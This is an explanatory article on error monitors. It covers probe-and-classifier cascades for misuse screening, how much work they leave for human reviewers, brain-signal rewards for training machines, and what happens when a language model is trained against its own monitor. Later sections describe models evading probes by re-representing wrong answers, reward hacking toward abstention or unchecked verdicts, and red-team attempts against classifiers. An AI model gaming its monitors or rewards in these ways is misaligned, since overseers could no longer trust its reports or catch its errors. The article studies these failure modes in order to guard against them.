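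The checker can't catch the ten wrong actions that the probe misses, because it never receives them. Its judgments of the rest must also be reasonably independent of the model's. If it tends to accept the same false claims as the model, its hit rate will be lower than its results on other errors suggest.

### Cascades at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic have tested cascades at scale, though for detecting misuse. Google's system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a low threshold, flags it if the score is above a high one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade could make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

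Long prompts caused serious failures in some of the probes. The researchers hid requests for help with cyberattacks among large amounts of ordinary code, and also tested long prompts with no such request:

| Classifier | Long attack prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which uses a weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
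| Probe that uses the highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes the signal from a short passage in a long prompt. If 100 suspicious tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score 0, the average is less than 0.001. In a cascade, the averaging probe would miss nearly all of these prompts and so would not send them to the stronger model. Averaging could also hide a single false claim in a long answer.

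Looking for the highest-scoring passage avoids this, but some designs that looked for it raised many false alarms on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much. Even the ten-token design missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

Anthropic's cascade screens for requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the conversation. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that errors overlapped less between the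 probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which makes the combination more accurate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of a two-stage system on a month of real traffic. A probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, which cleared about 99% of those cases, so the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that sent everything to a single classifier. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic would by itself reduce computation by a factor of about 18, and a more efficient second classifier probably accounts for much of the rest. The paper puts the added computation at about 1% of what the main model uses.

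People hired to attack the system spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

These results show that the architecture works, but not that hidden states reveal the model's own errors. Evidence of misuse is usually somewhere in the conversation, so a second model can find it by reading carefully. But the second model may miss a factual error unless it has knowledge that the first one lacked or a document to check against.

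### The load on human reviewers

The last step in both companies' cascades is software. When the last step is a person, the number of alarms matters more, because people are slow and expensive. If each review takes five minutes, the 567 alarms from the single monitor would take about 47 hours to review, and the 122 from the cascade would take about 10.

The delay for each case grows faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average time from alarm to decision is

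$$W = \frac{t}{1-u}$$

where $t$ is the average review time and $u$ is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. With five-minute reviews, a decision takes 10 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, and 50 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A small rise in the false-alarm rate can therefore leave payments waiting much longer.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The medical-question system's 32% reduction in delivered errors counts every wrong answer handed to a person as an avoided error, whether or not the person would have answered correctly. In the cascade example, if reviewers caught only 80% of the wrong actions that reached them, the overall hit rate would fall from 72% to 58%. Reviewers may also start approving cases without checking them properly when seven out of eight alarms are false, as with the single monitor.

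## Training on the signal and the gaming it invites

A system can also learn from its error signal through training, which changes how it behaves from then on, whereas a correction uses each reading once, for a single command or answer. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, fewer studies have used ErrPs for learning than for correcting single errors.

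### Error potentials as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. The reward is hard to define when only the user knows the goal. An ErrP is a suitable reward because it marks an action as wrong, and reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing which action was right.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, tested the idea with 12 volunteers and three devices: a cursor on a line of nine positions, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Each volunteer first watched about 350 movements, 20% of them wrong, while the software learned to recognise that person's error potentials. This took 25 minutes on average. The device then started again with random moves towards a target that only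 the volunteer knew. After each move, the decoder classified the volunteer's EEG as error or no error, and a standard algorithm called Q-learning updated the device's estimate of how good that move was:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\right]$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$ from position $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $x'$ is the position the device reaches. The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose all estimates start at 0, η is 0.2, and the reward is −1 if a step evokes an ErrP and 1 if it doesn't. A step to the right without an ErrP then gets a value of 0.2 and a step to the left with one gets −0.2, so the device will favour moving right from that position.

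The decoders were right only 73% to 74% of the time on average, but the devices still reached about 12 targets in each run of 100 moves, compared with 2.3 for random moves. The cursor eventually needed only 1.19 times the minimum number of moves, and the robots needed about twice the minimum.

A monitor that is right 74% of the time would slow down most good interfaces if it cancelled their commands. Its output can still be used for training, because learning combines many readings of the same move. If the reward is −1 for a move the monitor flags as an error and 1 for any other, the average reward is $1-2f$ for a right move and $1-2s$ for a wrong one, where $s$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Right moves therefore average $2(s-f)$ more than wrong ones, which is positive whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. If a decoder recognises 74% of both right and wrong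 moves, the majority of five independent readings is right 89% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 94% of the time. A cursor with nine positions makes about 11 moves from each position in a run of 100.

Averaging removes only random mistakes. If the decoder mistook the eye movements that accompany leftward steps for error potentials, the device would learn to go right wherever the target was. Iturrate and colleagues therefore checked whether their classifiers could tell movement directions apart when all the moves were correct, or all incorrect. Average accuracy was 49% to 52%, no better than chance. The robots also learned to reach targets that had not appeared during calibration.

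The signal also doesn't train the device to correct errors that the user doesn't notice, such as a cursor veering by only a few degrees.

### Robot arms and an adaptive interface

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. The software replayed EEG that other researchers had recorded from 12 people watching a real robot, not the simulated arm, and a fixed decoder turned it into a reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with this reward, compared with 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalized for collisions. Even recordings that the decoder classified poorly helped the arm learn.

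A follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the error signal counted:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\,(0.5 - p)$$

Here $p$ is the decoder's probability that the observer saw an error, and β is the weight of the signal.

| Weight β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
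| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |

At the highest weight, the arm succeeded less often than with no error signal, but it had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that it had become too cautious. An arm can collect this reward at every step by avoiding anything that looks like an error, even if it never moves the can. Success varied so much between runs that it is uncertain how the middle weights ranked by success.

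An interface can also use ErrPs to learn to decode its user's commands. With two possible commands, an error implies that the user wanted the other one, so the software can relabel the recording and train on it. With more than two, an ErrP rules out only the command that the interface chose, and earlier studies discarded those recordings. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, which can learn from every trial. The reward was 0 for trials with an ErrP and 1 for trials without one.

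They tested this on existing recordings of imagined hand movements and assumed the software detected every error. Performance was still near chance for two of the nine people in a public data set. The researchers also recorded people playing a fast version of the game Snake that allowed only about two seconds for each imagined movement. They tested the method on the eight of 21 players whose brain activity differed at least somewhat between left and right. It worked very well for one of them, but three had EEG signals that were hard to tell apart, a problem that even a perfect reward can't fix.

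### Training people on their own error signal

In those experiments a machine learned from a person's error signal, but in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, people learned from their own. For five days, 32 volunteers steered a cursor with a joystick, and on half the trials it veered by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees. After each trial, half the volunteers said whether they had noticed the cursor veer and were told whether they were right. The others didn't answer during training. Instead, a decoder looked for an error potential, and the screen showed a green circle if the decoder was right about whether the cursor had veered, or a red cross if it was wrong. Short tests without feedback measured this second group's perception.

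| Rotation | Feedback on | Noticed on day 1 | Noticed on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | Answers | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| 3° | Error potentials | 31.3% | 53.1% |
| 6° | Answers | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| 6° | Error potentials | 71.9% | 89.8% |

For 3-degree rotations, the group that trained on error potentials improved significantly more, although its lead on the last day narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0575). For 6-degree rotations, its lead on the last day was significant, but the difference in the rate of improvement was not. In this group, the Pe, the wave that tracks awareness of errors, also grew after 3-degree rotations. Training on the signal therefore seems to have improved the perception that the signal measures.

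It is unclear how much of the gain came from the brain signal. The feedback also revealed whether the cursor had veered, and no comparison group received sham feedback unrelated to their EEG. The growth of the Pe did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that trained on error potentials also started unusually low at 3 degrees, so some of its improvement there may have been a return to normal. The scores count only rotated trials, so people could have raised them by becoming more willing to say that the cursor had veered.

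The feedback was hard to game because a person could get green circles consistently only if their brain responded differently to trials with and without a rotation. Someone whose brain produced an error potential on every trial would have seen a red cross on every trial without a rotation.

### Goodhart's law

The equivalent for a language model is to train its hidden states to separate right answers from wrong ones, using marked answers. Alkiek and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned their model to make its correctness easier to predict. Training a model only to lower its probe's error score is riskier, because the score can fall without the answers improving.

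Training a model to lower the error probability reported by a probe can make the probe unreliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the probe calculates the probability of an error as $\sigma(2h_1 - 1)$. Before training, wrong answers have the hidden state (2, 0) and score 0.95, while right answers have (0, 0) and score 0.27. Training that penalises high scores could teach the model to give the right answer. It could also leave the wrong answer in place and change its hidden state to (0, 2), which also scores 0.27 because the probe ignores $h_2$.

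The number of alarms can't show which of these happened. In this invented case, a model answers 100 questions before and after training:

| | Before | After: fewer errors | After: same errors, represented differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| Right answers flagged | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Total alarms | 31 | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong answers missed | 6 | 2 | 20 |

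The risk depends partly on how the probe's score enters the training. One method has the model write several answers, scores them with the probe, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Another adds the score to the training loss and calculates how each number in the hidden state affects it. For a linear probe with weights $w_j$, that effect is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j} = p(1-p)\,w_j$$

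If the score is 0.65 and the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, the score changes at rates of 0.18, 0.07 and −0.23 as the corresponding hidden-state values increase. Training can lower the score directly by reducing the first two values and raising the third, whether or not the answer changes. When the score is used only as a reward, training lacks this direct information about how to change the hidden state.

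### Probes as training rewards

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried both methods on a model with a billion parameters. They measured toxic language instead of wrong answers, which made labels cheap because a text classifier could supply them. In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. Either probes or the text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies, and training made the model favour the first over the second. The researchers then tested probes that had played no part in the training, and new ones trained on the updated model:

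| What picked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training with the probes reduced toxicity from the original model's rate of 23%, and the probes used in training lost little accuracy, with AUROCs still at 0.98 to 0.99. Training with the text classifier harmed detection more, although it did not target any probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between replies by probe score encourages the model to keep representing toxicity clearly. But they ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so toxicity rates of 11% and 14% differ by only three replies.

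In the second experiment, the model was trained to imitate toxic comments, with the probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. Toxic replies rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it. The probes used for the penalty had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 after ordinary training, which may be a mild sign of gaming. New probes reached 0.96 to 0.97, so the information was still present in the model.

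*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. A second pair scores the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for most of them.

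The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that did not come from the model making fewer of them unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

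The results in the last two rows require the monitor to keep running, and the 58% figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without any reinforcement learning, the same monitor and in-text corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

Prasad and colleagues looked for several signs of gaming. The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it was not avoiding errors by saying less. Gemini picked the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so its general quality had not obviously fallen. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they were run on the trained model's hidden states or the original's.

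The good result may be partly because the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, rather than those of the model being trained. The model being trained therefore couldn't earn a higher reward by changing how it represented a false claim, much as a robot can't change the brain of the person watching it. The model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score too highly, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might lead to this.

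The researchers also used Gemini to grade the final answers, so the results could miss false claims that Gemini wrongly accepts, although they checked samples by hand. They used probes to save money. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes agents that answer from retrieved documents and learn from a reward based on a model's internal attention signals. Like the scorer in *Features as Rewards*, the classifier that calculates the reward stays fixed, so that the reward doesn't shift while the agents learn. Freezing only the classifier gives less protection than freezing the model whose internals it reads, because those internals can still change.

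### Choosing the quietest model

A monitor can become a target even if its score never enters the training. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model and releases the one that raises fewer alarms. For each version, the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the table gives the results for 1,000 answers:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 40% |
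| Total alarms | 102 | 85 |
| Wrong answers missed | 24 | 60 |

The developer would release version B, which makes more mistakes, and the monitor misses more of them. The same can happen when a team keeps adjusting a prompt or data set until there are fewer alarms.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Public benchmarks create a similar pressure against abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that always guesses gets the best score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small.

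They tested how this affects a simple safeguard with four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
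| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer competing on accuracy would leave it out, and would have the same reason to leave out a hidden-state monitor that triggers abstention. If scoring deducts a point for each wrong answer, all four models score higher with the check.

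Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the question stated the scoring rule, versions of the safeguard adapted to that rule improved scores at every penalty tested, including zero. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state such a penalty.

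Paying for abstention during training can cause the opposite problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay one response without checking it. In one experiment, a small model earned $b$ for saying "I don't know" to a school mathematics problem and $r$ for a right answer. If $p$ is the share of its answers that are right, answering pays better on average when

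$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The model started with $p$ at about 0.70, so if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" should earn less than 0.70. In the experiments, no run that started above the threshold ended up giving only the unchecked response. At low enough ratios, the mathematics model stopped answering nearly all problems, including ones it could have solved.

In another experiment, models had to judge whether a computer program was correct. They received a reward for every verdict of "correct", without any check, but for "buggy" only if they also gave an input on which the program failed. Before training, one model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so if the two rewards were equal, it would get more reward by calling every program correct. With a much larger reward for proven bugs ($pr/b$ = 3), two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

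The same reward design made another model produce false claims that statements followed from a set of rules. A probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before the training could still tell which statements really followed. The model's hidden states therefore still carried this information, and a monitor kept out of the training could have caught the false claims. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 study by Fel and colleagues, in which a probe stayed largely reliable even when training used its score, as long as training did not backpropagate through the probe.

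### Keeping the monitor reliable

The simplest safeguard is to train with one set of probes and monitor with another. In Prasad and colleagues' system, the probes that flagged false claims were not used to reward the model. On the trained model's answers, without corrections in the text, they caught 61% of the false claims, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. These figures don't show whether training weakened the monitor, because the earlier test (AUROC 0.94) used claims that Gemini had marked out, not ones the probe had found.

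A probe kept out of training can still stop working. Ordinary fine-tuning can make it stale, and in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, training with the text classifier harmed the held-out probes more than training with other probes did. A developer who chooses between model versions by their alarm counts is also selecting on the monitor's output. Comparing the versions by their errors on marked answers avoids this.

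Held-out probes are most useful when they differ from the ones used in training. Two probes that read the same layer and learned from similar examples may depend on the same features, so a change that hides errors from one can hide them from both. If the training probe's score improves while a held-out probe still flags as many errors as before, the developer has a reason to suspect gaming. Agreement between the probes is weaker evidence that the model has improved, since both may be missing the same errors.

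Training a new probe after each update can recover information that has moved within the hidden states, as in the two-number example, but not information that training has removed. The new probe also needs newly marked answers from the updated model, and those marks must come from outside the monitor. If people mark only the answers that raised an alarm, they won't find the errors that the monitor has begun to miss.

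The number of marked answers can be large. With $n$ independent errors and a true hit rate $s$, the measured hit rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If a monitor's hit rate is 80%, measured on 100 errors, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the measurement is uncertain by about 8 points either way. That is just precise enough to detect a fall to 70%. If the model gets 5% of its answers wrong, finding 100 errors means marking about 2,000 randomly chosen answers. Marking is easier with test questions whose answers are known, but a model can do well on these and still fail on its users' requests. A person may have to work out the right answer to each of those requests.
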